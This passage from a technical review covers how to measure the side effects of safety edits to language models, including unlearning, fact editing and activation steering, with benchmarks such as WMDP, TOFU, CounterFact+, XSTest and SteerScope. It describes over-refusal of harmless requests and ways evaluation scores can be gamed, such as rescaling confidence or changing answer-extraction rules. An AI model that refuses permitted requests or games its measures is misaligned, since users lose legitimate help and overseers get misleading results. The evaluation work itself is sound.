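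Work on classifiers simpler than language models shows how deletion can produce false confidence. *Delete and Retain* (Goel and Sridhar, 2025) removes a whole category from a program that sorts documents by topic. The last step deletes the category's output and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. If a document had scores of 90% for medicine, 8% for space and 2% for sport, deleting medicine would label it "space" with 80% confidence. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning in image classifiers can badly disturb uncertainty estimates without changing the predicted labels.

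### Repairing confidence, and gaming the measures

The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides the score z of every option by the same number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σ exp(z(w) / T)

The sum runs over all options w. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Changing T doesn't change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses T using a separate set of questions with known answers.

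This helps some models more than others. Wang and colleagues used it on two recent models before any unlearning. ECE fell from 0.144 to 0.062 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.077 to 0.075 for Gemma4-31B.

Temperature scaling can correct confidence that is too high or too low overall, but it cannot restore a lost ordering. Suppose the questions in the opening example have two options each. Edit X is the one already described, with 98% confidence on easier questions and 82% on harder ones. Edit Y gives the same answers, but with 90% confidence on every question:

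| | Confidence, easier / harder | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% / 54% | 0.02 | 0.178 | 0.71 |
| Edit X | 98% / 82% | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.71 |
| Edit X, rescaled with T = 2 | 87.5% / 68% | 0.08 | 0.191 | 0.71 |
| Edit Y | 90% / 90% | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Edit Y, rescaled with T = 2.6 | 70% / 70% | 0.00 | 0.210 | 0.50 |

After rescaling, the help service works again with edit X, because the harder questions fall below the 80% threshold and go to staff. Edit Y now has a perfect ECE, but the service would send every question to staff, and no other threshold would separate the harder questions from the easier ones. A developer who chose between the edits by ECE would pick the wrong one, so she should also report AUROC or the area under the risk–coverage curve. With two answer options, rescaling leaves both of these ranking measures unchanged. With more options,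 it can reorder some answers, but not based on which of them are right.

A model can also get a good ECE by losing ability and confidence together. In one of Anand's runs, 1,000 edits with a method called AlphaEdit cut the MMLU score from 62.75% to 27.5%, close to guessing, but ECE improved from 0.296 to 0.273. In another run with the same edits in a different order, ECE worsened to 0.410.

Temperature scaling can also hide damage if the developer applies it only to the edited model. Many models are already badly calibrated, so a rescaled edited model may be better calibrated than the unscaled original even if the edit made calibration worse. For a fair comparison, the developer should fit a separate T for each model on the same questions, then test both models on new ones. The developer should also report the unscaled scores, because some people may run the edited model without the correction.

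## Testing knowledge and behaviour close to the edit

A safety edit tends to do most of its unintended harm to knowledge and behaviour that resemble its target. For ROME, the reason follows from the formula. The edit adds Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ to a weight matrix, so the value that the matrix returns for any other subject's key k changes by

Λ · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk

Everything after the dot is a single number, which is large when k resembles the target's key k\*. If this number is 40% as large for a neighbouring subject as for the target, the neighbour's value moves 40% as far. If it is zero, the neighbour's value doesn't change. Unlearning and steering have no formula this simple, but texts on similar subjects produce similar activations, so changing how a model responds to one text usually affects how it responds to similar ones.

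Few questions in a general test are close to the edit's target, so damage there has little effect on the average score, just as an MMLU average can hide a large loss in one subject. A developer therefore needs tests made up entirely of questions close to the target, and must decide which losses on them count as damage.

### Which losses count as damage

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a specified set of training data. Their reference is a model retrained from scratch on all the original data except the forget set F. Unlearning succeeds if

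Dist(edited model, model retrained without F) ≤ τ

where Dist is a measure of distance and τ is the largest distance allowed. Strictly, the definition compares distributions of models, because training involves chance.

By this standard, an edit should sometimes reduce a model's ability. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and this made the model better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, so the edited model should lose it too. A lower score on new problems would then suggest that the edit worked, and an unchanged score would suggest that the data still influenced the model.

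People who use the model will often judge differently. A doctor wants it to know ordinary biology, whichever documents the knowledge came from. *The WMDP Benchmark* also starts from what knowledge is for. It sorts biology by how dangerous it is, from facts about mitochondria to instructions for making smallpox, and aims to keep as much of the general knowledge as possible. The two standards disagree in both directions:

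| Knowledge | Retrained reference | Safety policy |
|---|---|---|
| How flu vaccines work, which many retained textbooks explain | keep | keep |
| A gene-therapy technique described only in the removed papers | lose | the developer must decide |
| A way to make a virus spread faster, which retained websites also describe | keep | lose |

Yoon and colleagues accept that safety goals like the one in the last row are worthwhile, but they class WMDP as a test of suppressed capability because its target isn't defined by a specific set of training data. A safety edit has to be judged first against the policy, since a model that matched the retrained reference might still be dangerous. The retrained reference can help show whether the edit removed too much. If a model that never saw the forget set could answer a harmless question, removing that data can't explain why the edited model fails to answer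 it.

Retraining a large model usually costs too much, so Yoon and colleagues suggest substituting a version saved before the model first saw the forget set, or a smaller retraining study.

### Hazardous and medical virology

Suppose a developer wants a model that can help medical students with virology but can't help anyone build a biological weapon. RMU, applied to the open chat model Zephyr-7B, shows how such an edit can go wrong. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reproduce these scores from the developers of RMU:

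| Test | Original | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| Virology (MMLU) | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| College biology (MMLU) | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity (WMDP) | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| Computer security (MMLU) | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| College computer science (MMLU) | 50.0% | 49.0% |

The MMLU average fell by only one point, but the virology score fell to the level of random guessing. Computer security, the subject closest to the other target, lost 20 points. The two college subjects, which are slightly less related to the targets, lost five points or less.

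*The WMDP Benchmark* describes the lost subject as introductory virology and concludes that the method removes too much. Comparison with a model retrained without the research papers in the forget set would probably support that conclusion, because such a model could still have learned introductory virology from textbooks and encyclopaedias. Nobody has retrained Zephyr without those papers to confirm this.

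Thaker and colleagues showed that a filter can separate hazardous biology questions from medical virology questions, even though the subjects overlap. The filter sorts questions into hazardous and harmless before the model answers. It cut the hazardous biology score to about 32% and left the virology score at about 50%. But the researchers had trained the filter on half of the test questions. When they trained it on the research papers instead, it sorted the questions no better than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that an unlearning method could learn the same distinction from the papers alone.

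The developer in this example should write separate sets of questions for introductory virology, specialist medical virology and hazardous knowledge. The first set could include a question on how long a measles patient is infectious, and the second a question on how gene therapy uses a harmless virus to carry DNA into cells. If a fifth of the answers change from right to wrong or the reverse after the edit, 200 questions per set would be enough to measure the change in score to within about six points.

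Whether a loss on the specialist set is acceptable is a policy decision. *The WMDP Benchmark* treats the engineering of viruses for gene therapy as hazardous despite its medical benefits, on the grounds that the general public gains little from it. It suggests giving everyday users the edited model and approved users, such as virologists, the original. A loss on specialist questions would then be acceptable in the public model, but a loss on introductory questions would not.

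### Neighbouring facts after a model edit

The standard test of whether a model edit has changed neighbouring facts is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements released with the ROME editing method. For example, if an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, CounterFact supplies other native French speakers, such as Montesquieu. The test counts how often the edited model still gives "French" a higher probability than "English" for them.

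Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, found this test too lenient. After ROME had moved the Louvre to Rome in a small GPT-2 model, merely mentioning the Louvre led the model to say that Obama was born in Rome. The original test doesn't mention the edited subject, so it misses this fault. Their stricter version, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each question: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". These are the shares of neighbouring facts that GPT-J kept:

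| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Restrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also lost 20 points, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The test therefore accounts for 20 of the 46 points that ROME lost, and the rest must have another cause. MEMIT did best on CounterFact, but restrained fine-tuning did best on the stricter CounterFact+.

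Comparing only two words can also miss an edit that makes related words, such as "Vatican", more probable. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also measured KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Adding the edit to the prompt made this divergence about five times as large for ROME and about 60% larger for restrained fine-tuning.

Some neighbouring facts ought to change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests for both wanted and unwanted changes. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its six criteria. If an edit moved the Louvre to Rome, they would lead to questions like these:

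| Criterion | Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Which museums are in Rome? | yes |
| Compositionality I | In which country is the Louvre? | yes |
| Compositionality II | In which city does the Mona Lisa hang? | yes |
| Subject aliasing | Where is the Musée du Louvre? | yes |
| Relation specificity | Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | no |
| Preservation | After an edit that adds one painting to the Louvre, which others hang there? | no |

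The well-known editing methods often failed to update related facts to match an edit. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. If an edit moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, the model should also say the museum is in Italy. On a test that counted every other changed answer about the Louvre as damage, an edit would score better if the model still said the museum was in France.

A list of neighbouring facts chosen by human judgement may miss the ones the edit is most likely to damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that unwanted changes mainly follow closeness in the model's internal representations, which can differ from closeness in meaning. To account for this, a developer can run the original model on a large pool of harmless questions and add to the test those whose activations at the edited layer are most similar to the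 target's.

### TOFU and its utility score

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is an unlearning benchmark that makes it practical to produce the retrained reference. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. They train a model on all 200, then make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model can have learned about them only from this training, so the researchers can get the reference by training another copy of the starting model on just the remaining authors.

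Three sets of questions test for damage at increasing distances from the target: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Each set gets three scores between 0 and 1:

- **Probability.** For the invented authors, this is P(a | q)^(1/|a|), where a is the correct answer to question q and |a| is its length in tokens. For the other two sets, it is the correct answer's share of the total probability of several listed answers.
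- **ROUGE-L.** This is the overlap in wording with the correct answer.
- **Truth ratio.** R is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct answer, with each probability adjusted for length. The score is max(0, 1 − R). If the wrong answers average 0.15 and the correct one gets 0.60, R is 0.25 and the score is 0.75.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores:

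utility = 9 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

As with the overall score in AxBench, one very low value pulls utility down sharply, but utility doesn't show how far the damage lies from the target. If all nine scores start at 0.8 and the three for the remaining invented authors fall to 0.5, utility falls to 0.67. It would fall just as far if the three scores for world facts dropped instead, although that would be a much stranger side effect. The developer should therefore report the three sets separately. Small losses will still be hard to see, because the set on real authors has only 100 questions and the one on world facts 117, according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). Papers also use the name "model utility" for different formulas. *KUDA* (2026) combines six scores for each set, so its results aren't comparable with the original ones.

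Maini and colleagues used GradDiff (gradient ascent plus a retain loss) to make Llama-2-7B forget ten invented authors. As expected, the damage was greatest for knowledge closest to the edit. As the model forgot its targets, its ROUGE-L score fell sharply for the remaining invented authors, less for real authors, and hardly at all for world facts, so a test of general knowledge alone would have shown almost no damage. In some of their other runs, this order disappeared because the model answered everything with gibberish.

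### Questions that mix harmless and forgotten content

TOFU and WMDP test forgotten and retained content in separate questions, but users often combine the two in one question. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, can also be used as a weapon.

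Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. The retrained reference model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors replied to the whole prompt, "I'm not sure I can help with that." Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect questions about the forget set and distorts them before the model reads them. In one example it left the whole prompt unchanged, and the model named the forgotten author. Across all the pairs, both methods more often refused to answer either question, and they scored much lower on the retained questions than when those questions were asked alone. Pairing the questions affected gradient ascent much less, though its scores on retained questions were already lower.

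In a second experiment, the researchers took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19. The right answer was still there and the new option was usually absurd, so the questions should have become easier. They generally did for the original Zephyr-7B. But after RMU, accuracy fell by about 28 points across all subjects and nearly 30 in college biology. This is probably because RMU trains the model to scramble its activations on text about dangerous viruses, and a single name was enough to trigger the scrambling in an unrelated question.

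The comparison with the original model makes this result convincing. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a longer list of terms from the forget set, and accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. After gradient ascent and NPO, accuracy fell little or not at all, and sometimes rose slightly. Those methods make a model less likely to output the forgotten terms, which may have helped the models rule out the inserted option.

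Hu and colleagues also joined whole questions, as in the TOFU experiment, and measured how much the edited model's answer to the harmless question overlapped with the original model's answer. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter by gradient ascent, the overlap fell from 0.31 when the harmless question was asked alone to 0.14 when it followed one about Harry Potter. For hazardous biology and chemistry, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. These figures probably overstate the damage, because joining questions can change the original model's answers too, and the researchers report no score for that model on the joined questions. In one of their examples, the original model's answer about a theorem in number theory changed when a question about norovirus came first.

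A developer can build a similar test from her own questions. She might mention a dangerous virus in a request to proofread a letter, or follow a question about vaccine storage with one about weapons. After a safety edit, the model should still proofread the letter and answer the storage question, but decline the weapons question. She should also run the same prompts on the original model, so that she can allow for any difficulty caused by their format.

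### How a retain set can hide damage

The choice of retain set affects both how much damage an unlearning method does and how much of that damage a test can find. Like the earlier checks, tests of nearby knowledge are less informative when their questions resemble the retain set, because a good score then shows mainly that the model kept what it was trained to keep.

TOFU has this problem because its forget and retain sets look alike. Both contain short questions about invented authors that usually include the author's full name. Unlearning methods may also train on the same retain questions that later test them. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, GradDiff used only one retain example for each forget example, so it trained on just part of the retain set and the damage was still visible. Training repeatedly on every retain question would probably have raised the score without protecting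 any other facts. The researchers say a future version could forbid using the original retain set.

When all the questions share a form, shortcuts also become possible. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searched each question and answer for the full names of forgotten authors and replaced any match with an apology. It declined at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and did not lower the score on the retain set. It failed on one question that gave only a surname, as real users' questions often do. On WMDP, the classifier in ECO had learned to look for the word "college", which appeared in the headings of the harmless questions but not of the hazardous ones. Without the headings, it was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

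Choosing a retain set from a distant subject avoids some of these problems but leaves nearby knowledge unprotected. RMU's developers acknowledge that their method can't select exactly what to keep when it uses Wikitext. They had rejected harmless biology texts because these restored some of the target knowledge, but they recommend that others try them. Maini and colleagues also expect that data close in meaning to the forget set would make the best retain set. The two groups' views are largely compatible, since nearby examples protect nearby knowledge but also restore the target if they are too close to it.

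Whichever retain set the developer chooses, she can keep some nearby material out of training and use it for testing. For the virology edit, she might train on questions about measles and flu and test on hepatitis and HIV. She should write some of the test questions in a different form, such as a patient's letter instead of a short question. If the model does well on measles and flu but poorly on hepatitis, the retain set has protected little beyond its own examples. The model may also answer short questions about hepatitis well but do poorly on letters, in which case the protection depends on the form of the question.

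### Side effects on other behaviours

Behaviours close to a target are harder to guess than facts close to one. Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time and scored the model's answers for 67 behaviours. They used 96 prompts, from requests for help with code to borderline harmful questions, and generated four answers to each prompt at each of five steering strengths. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength. They then multiplied the average slope by the range of strengths to estimate how much steering one behaviour changed another.

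Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant effect, depending on the model. Steering some behaviours caused many more side effects than steering others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering detection of harmful intent changed nine. The dominant pattern mentioned earlier runs from terse answers to elaborate ones, so a developer should always check whether steering has changed how much the model explains or volunteers. But about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed this pattern. Effects on safety behaviours also differed considerably between model families, so results from one family are a poor guide to another.

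The scores come from a judge model. They had a rank correlation of 0.93 with a second judge's scores, but blind human ratings reproduced their ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours. Some of the measured side effects may therefore reflect how language models grade text more than differences a reader would notice.

Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This works badly partly because each pair has only one similarity value, but the two behaviours often affect each other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, and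 for these pairs any symmetric measure must be wrong about one of the two effects.

Most mutual effects did have the same sign, so asymmetry can't be the only reason why similarity predicts so little. Similarity also ignores what happens to a push on its way through the network. Later layers transform it, and the direction that makes a model produce a behaviour may differ from the one that reveals the behaviour in its activations. Ong and colleagues built a forecast that allows for both:

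predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, and the vector rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j in a later layer. The matrix W, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, estimates how the layers in between transform an activation. Leaving out W made the forecasts worse.

Among the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Knowing which behaviours tend to change, whatever is steered, predicted the size of an effect better than the method did. A forecast needs at most about 2,000 ordinary answers, while the full measurement needs some 128,000 steered ones, so the method can help a developer decide what to test first. It can't replace the tests, because it got at least a fifth of the signs wrong. Checking similarity to the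 refusal direction can't replace them either, because that similarity had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used established tests instead of a single judge's ratings of everything. Their benchmark covers nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning and social behaviours such as sycophancy, with 18 datasets. They steered three small open models to reduce bias, hallucination or refusal, and measured the side effects as

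entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

over the datasets outside the target area. If one of 16 datasets changes by 40 percentage points and the others stay the same, the result is 10 points, whereas the average change is only 2.5. The formula therefore gives weight to large isolated changes, but it counts an improvement as much as a loss.

Reasoning changed by less than 2 points on average in every case. Social behaviours and moral and political judgements changed most, by more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed nearly all of these changes. Their direction was also hard to predict. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

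These changes occurred even though Siu and colleagues had rejected every setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on a collection of everyday instructions. The limit helped, since removing it often more than doubled the side effects of steering against refusal or hallucination. But a low KL divergence on everyday instructions did not guarantee stable behaviour elsewhere.

### Refusing harmless requests

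The refusal experiments in SteeringSafety made models easier to misuse. Siu and colleagues left out the opposite edit, which a safety team would be more likely to want, because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. The side effects they report for refusal steering are therefore weak evidence about edits that make a model more cautious. A developer making such an edit needs to test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

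The best-known test of whether a model refuses harmless requests is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 unsafe prompts. The developer runs the original and edited models on both sets and has a judge model or a person sort each reply into an answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal. She needs both sets because a model could get a perfect score on the harmless prompts by answering everything, or on the unsafe prompts by refusing everything.

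Capability tests can miss over-refusal because their questions rarely sound dangerous. A model that has begun to refuse prompts containing the word "virus" or "kill" will still solve word problems and answer history questions. The dialogue benchmark, for example, missed over-refusal in Mistral-7B after circuit breaking.

XSTest covers many kinds of false alarm, so only a few of its prompts will concern any one target. After the virology edit, the developer should add harmless requests that use the same vocabulary as hazardous ones. For example, a user might ask how a hospital laboratory grows a flu virus for diagnosis, why some strains spread faster than others, or how to kill norovirus on a kitchen surface. Some of these requests should come late in a conversation or include a document that mentions a dangerous pathogen, because the mixed questions in TOFU led to refusals that did not appear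 with the separate questions.

Because XSTest is public, its prompts or close copies can end up in a retain set. The model may then learn to answer questions about killing a Python process but still refuse to explain how to kill norovirus. Results on fresh prompts, written by someone who hasn't seen the retain set, better predict what users will experience.

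## Choosing the strength of the edit and comparing methods

An edit that does nothing passes every test for damage, so a measure of damage means little without a measure of the edit's effect on its target. SteerScope, the October 2026 comparison of steering methods by Yang and colleagues, contains a clear example. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B towards chosen concepts, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on concept expression, relevance and fluency. These are the changes for two of the methods on English prompts:

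| Method | Concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUSteer | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| A-PSR | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

AUSteer, which steers a few selected parts of the network, did almost no harm, but it had no effect on the concept either. A ranking by damage alone would still put it first. A-PSR steers every layer, with a strength that varies from token to token.

The same problem arises when a developer compares two strengths of one method. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the strength of their refusal feature from 10 to 12, refusal of unsafe prompts rose by another five points, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 23. A developer who tested only one strength would miss this tradeoff.

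### Drawing the curve and freezing a setting

An effect–damage curve shows what each gain on the target costs. A developer can draw one and use it as follows:

1. Divide the prompts into three sets, one for building the edit, one for choosing its strength and one for the final test.
2. Choose strengths that range from almost no effect on the target to obvious damage. Yang and colleagues ran most steering methods at 14 strengths. For unlearning, strength could be the number of training steps, and for pruning, the share of weights removed.
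3. At each strength, measure the effect and every kind of damage on the second set of prompts. Plot effect on the horizontal axis and damage on the vertical axis, with a separate curve for each kind of damage.
4. Pick a strength by a rule written down in advance, such as the least damage among settings that refuse at least 90% of hazardous requests.
5. Freeze the strength, the prompts and the scoring program, then run the final test once.

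If the developer adjusts the edit after it fails the final test, she needs new questions for the next final test, because the old ones have influenced her choice. Freezing the scoring program matters as much as freezing the edit's strength. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

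To compare two methods, the developer checks how much damage each one does at the same effect. One method clearly beats another if it has more effect and does less damage. Often neither method wins clearly because their curves cross. For example, one may do less damage than the other at 70% refusal but more at 90%. A curve can also be jagged, so that one strength scores well but the strengths on either side of it don't. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks near-ties in favour of strengths whose neighbours also score well.

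### Is there a safe range?

Some evidence suggests that moderate steering does little damage to a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU and on a set of biomedical questions hardly fell for any feature. Beyond that range, it dropped sharply. These numbers are specific to that model and its dictionary of features, so another developer can't reuse them.

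The range was safe only as measured by those two benchmarks. Within that range, raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. An anti-abortion feature changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9 points. The researchers also warn that they tested 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. They estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which made the estimates noisier.

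In later, less encouraging work, Sprejer and colleagues found that Auto Steer greatly reduced accuracy at its default strength. The losses were modest for behaviours that the questions already brought out, such as being diplomatic, because steering had little to change, but severe where steering changed the answers most. Asking Auto Steer to make the 70B model motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%. These results show that a tool's default strength can lie well outside any safe range. They don't rule out such a range, because the researchers tried only one strength and Auto Steer changes several features at once.

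### Three comparisons

**No edit.** The original model has to answer the same prompts as the edited one, with the same template and sampling settings. It should answer them twice, because some answers change even without an edit. SteerScope's written answers, for example, are randomly sampled. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that even without sampling, rounding errors can make the same model answer differently on different hardware. The differences between the two runs show how much change the developer should expect from noise.

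The developer can compare the real edit with a random edit of the same size. For steering, she replaces the direction v with a random direction scaled to the same length, and repeats this with several random directions. For a weight edit, she adds random changes of the same total size, and for pruning, she removes the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same layers. If the random edit does as much damage as the real one, the size of the edit is probably the cause, and the obvious remedy is a weaker edit. If the random edit does much less damage, the damage comes from the particular direction or weights, so a better-targeted edit may help.

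Published results differ on how much harm a random or unrelated edit does. Ong and colleagues found that random directions hardly changed other behaviours, and in Anand's experiments random weight changes did much less harm than fact edits. But when O'Brien and colleagues steered an unrelated feature for philosophy, scores fell about as much as when they steered refusal. SteerScope's random control is a steering vector computed in the standard way from examples with shuffled labels. On Gemma-2-2B, this control lowered fluency by 0.004 points, while the vector from correctly labelled examples lowered it by 0.26. Part of that gap may be due to vector length, since the difference between two random halves of the same examples is naturally short unless it is rescaled.

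Reversing the direction is another useful control. Some weak edits in SteerScope slightly improved MMLU scores, but reversing the sign eliminated the gains or turned them into losses. The gains therefore came from the concept's direction rather than from just any small disturbance.

A prompt that asks for the same behaviour takes little work and leaves the model unchanged, so an edit should offer something that the prompt can't. The comparison should also account for how much each method changes behaviour. In the tests by Sprejer and colleagues, prompting didn't reduce accuracy, but this may be partly because it changed behaviour much less than Auto Steer did. Adding the prompt to Auto Steer gave the 8B model both more of the requested behaviour and more correct answers, which is a stronger argument against using Auto Steer alone.

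Prompts also have side effects, and their strength is hard to control. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, told Claude to hold various views on abortion. It chose anti-abortion answers 83% of the time when told to be "generally" anti-abortion, but only 68% of the time when told to be "strongly" so. Across the same set of prompts, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%. The researchers found that neither prompting nor feature steering was clearly better.

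Whether steering beats prompting can depend on the wording of the prompt. SteerScope includes a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept and a fixed sentence that demands content about the concept even if it makes no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, the model-written prompt raised the concept score by 1.08 points and lowered relevance by 0.04, while the fixed sentence raised the concept score by 1.45 and lowered relevance by 0.51. A-PSR had nearly the same effect on the concept score as the fixed sentence and lost less than half as much relevance, so a developer who tried only that sentence might conclude that steering was better. She should try several prompts and choose among them on the same data that she uses to choose the edit's strength.

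A prompt can't replace some safety edits. It doesn't remove hazardous knowledge from the model, and anyone who runs an open model can delete the prompt.

### SteerScope: 23 methods and one combined score

SteerScope compares 19 ways of steering activations with the two prompts, full fine-tuning and LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues applied nearly all of these methods to 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Of the 15 metrics, one uses the AxBench judge for concept expression to measure the effect, and 11 measure side effects. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

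The eleven side effects are relevance, fluency, MMLU, language understanding (SuperGLUE), mathematics (MATH), IFEval, truthfulness, two scores for social bias, the success rate of harmful requests, and the rate of false refusals. To combine them, the researchers first divide each change by the range of the scale, with the sign set so that a positive number means harm:

d = (original score − edited score) / range

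For measures where a lower score is better, they reverse the subtraction. They average d over the concepts for each measure, then take the unweighted average of the eleven results. For example, d is 0.1 if fluency falls from 1.8 to 1.6 on its scale from 0 to 2, or if accuracy in mathematics falls from 60% to 50%.

At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised concept expression on the 9B model by 1.30 points across all the concepts, with combined damage of 0.12. That damage could be a loss of 12% of the scale on every measure, or a loss of 44% on three measures and none on the other eight.

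On both models, whenever a steering method achieved more than the written prompt, it also did more combined damage, whatever its strength. Prompting still did not beat every method, because A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, and a developer who needs the stronger effect might accept the extra damage. Methods that train a direction generally did less damage for a given effect than methods that compute one directly from activations.

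Equal weights are an arbitrary choice, and they aren't quite equal in practice. Social bias counts twice and mathematics once, simply because bias has two scores. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights in each of three ways and counted how often no competitor beat the written prompt on both effect and damage:

| Weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
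| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Mostly on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The finding doesn't depend on the equal weights. It is less certain for a developer who cares about only one or two abilities, since some competitor did better in 8% to 11% of the draws with lopsided weights. The test also treats every measured score as exact, and it can't account for abilities that SteerScope doesn't measure, such as writing code.

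The separate side effects rank the methods less consistently on the 2B model. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the model fails many questions even without steering, which leaves less damage to observe. The ranking by false refusals was the outlier, with a weak or negative correlation with most of the others. This is probably because a badly damaged model answers harmless requests with irrelevant text, which a judge doesn't count as a refusal. A model can therefore have a low rate of false refusals despite heavy damage elsewhere, so a developer whose edit makes a model more cautious should report that rate separately.

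### Larger losses in other languages

Yang and colleagues built and tuned each edit in English, then tested it on the same prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are changes from the unedited Gemma-2-2B in the same language, with English first and the average of the other four languages second:

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
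| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

DiffMean is the difference between average activations, and HyperSteer uses a second network to produce a direction from a description of the concept. Both methods' effects carried over to the other languages almost perfectly, but the damage there was roughly double or worse. A developer who measured only the effect in Korean would conclude that the edit worked as well there as in English. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect on this model, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more outside English and nine reduced fluency more. On the 9B model, 14 of 15 methods reduced relevance more outside English and 10 reduced fluency more.

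### Limits of the comparison

Both Gemma models are small and come from one family released in 2024. The mathematics questions are all from the easiest level of MATH, and the judge scored answers of at most 128 tokens. Damage that builds up over a long solution or reply would hardly show, so strong steering might look worse on harder questions and longer answers. Some methods that steer a single layer might do better than these results suggest if they used a different layer. They always used layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one.

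The researchers also chose each method's strength using the same English prompts that they used to score it. This favours methods with an adjustable strength, because some settings will score well by luck, while the written prompt had only one setting. The main finding still holds, since the steering methods had many chances to beat the prompt and none did, but the bias matters more for small differences between steering methods. The targets were mostly topics to mention, not safety behaviours, so a developer who wants to increase refusal has to plot her own curve.

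### Pass marks instead of an average

Ding and colleagues released FaithSteer-BENCH in March 2026. They choose one strength for each method on separate calibration data, then keep it for every later test. The edited model has to pass three tests, with the same pass marks for all methods:

- **Control.** The average probability of the desired answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary much between questions.
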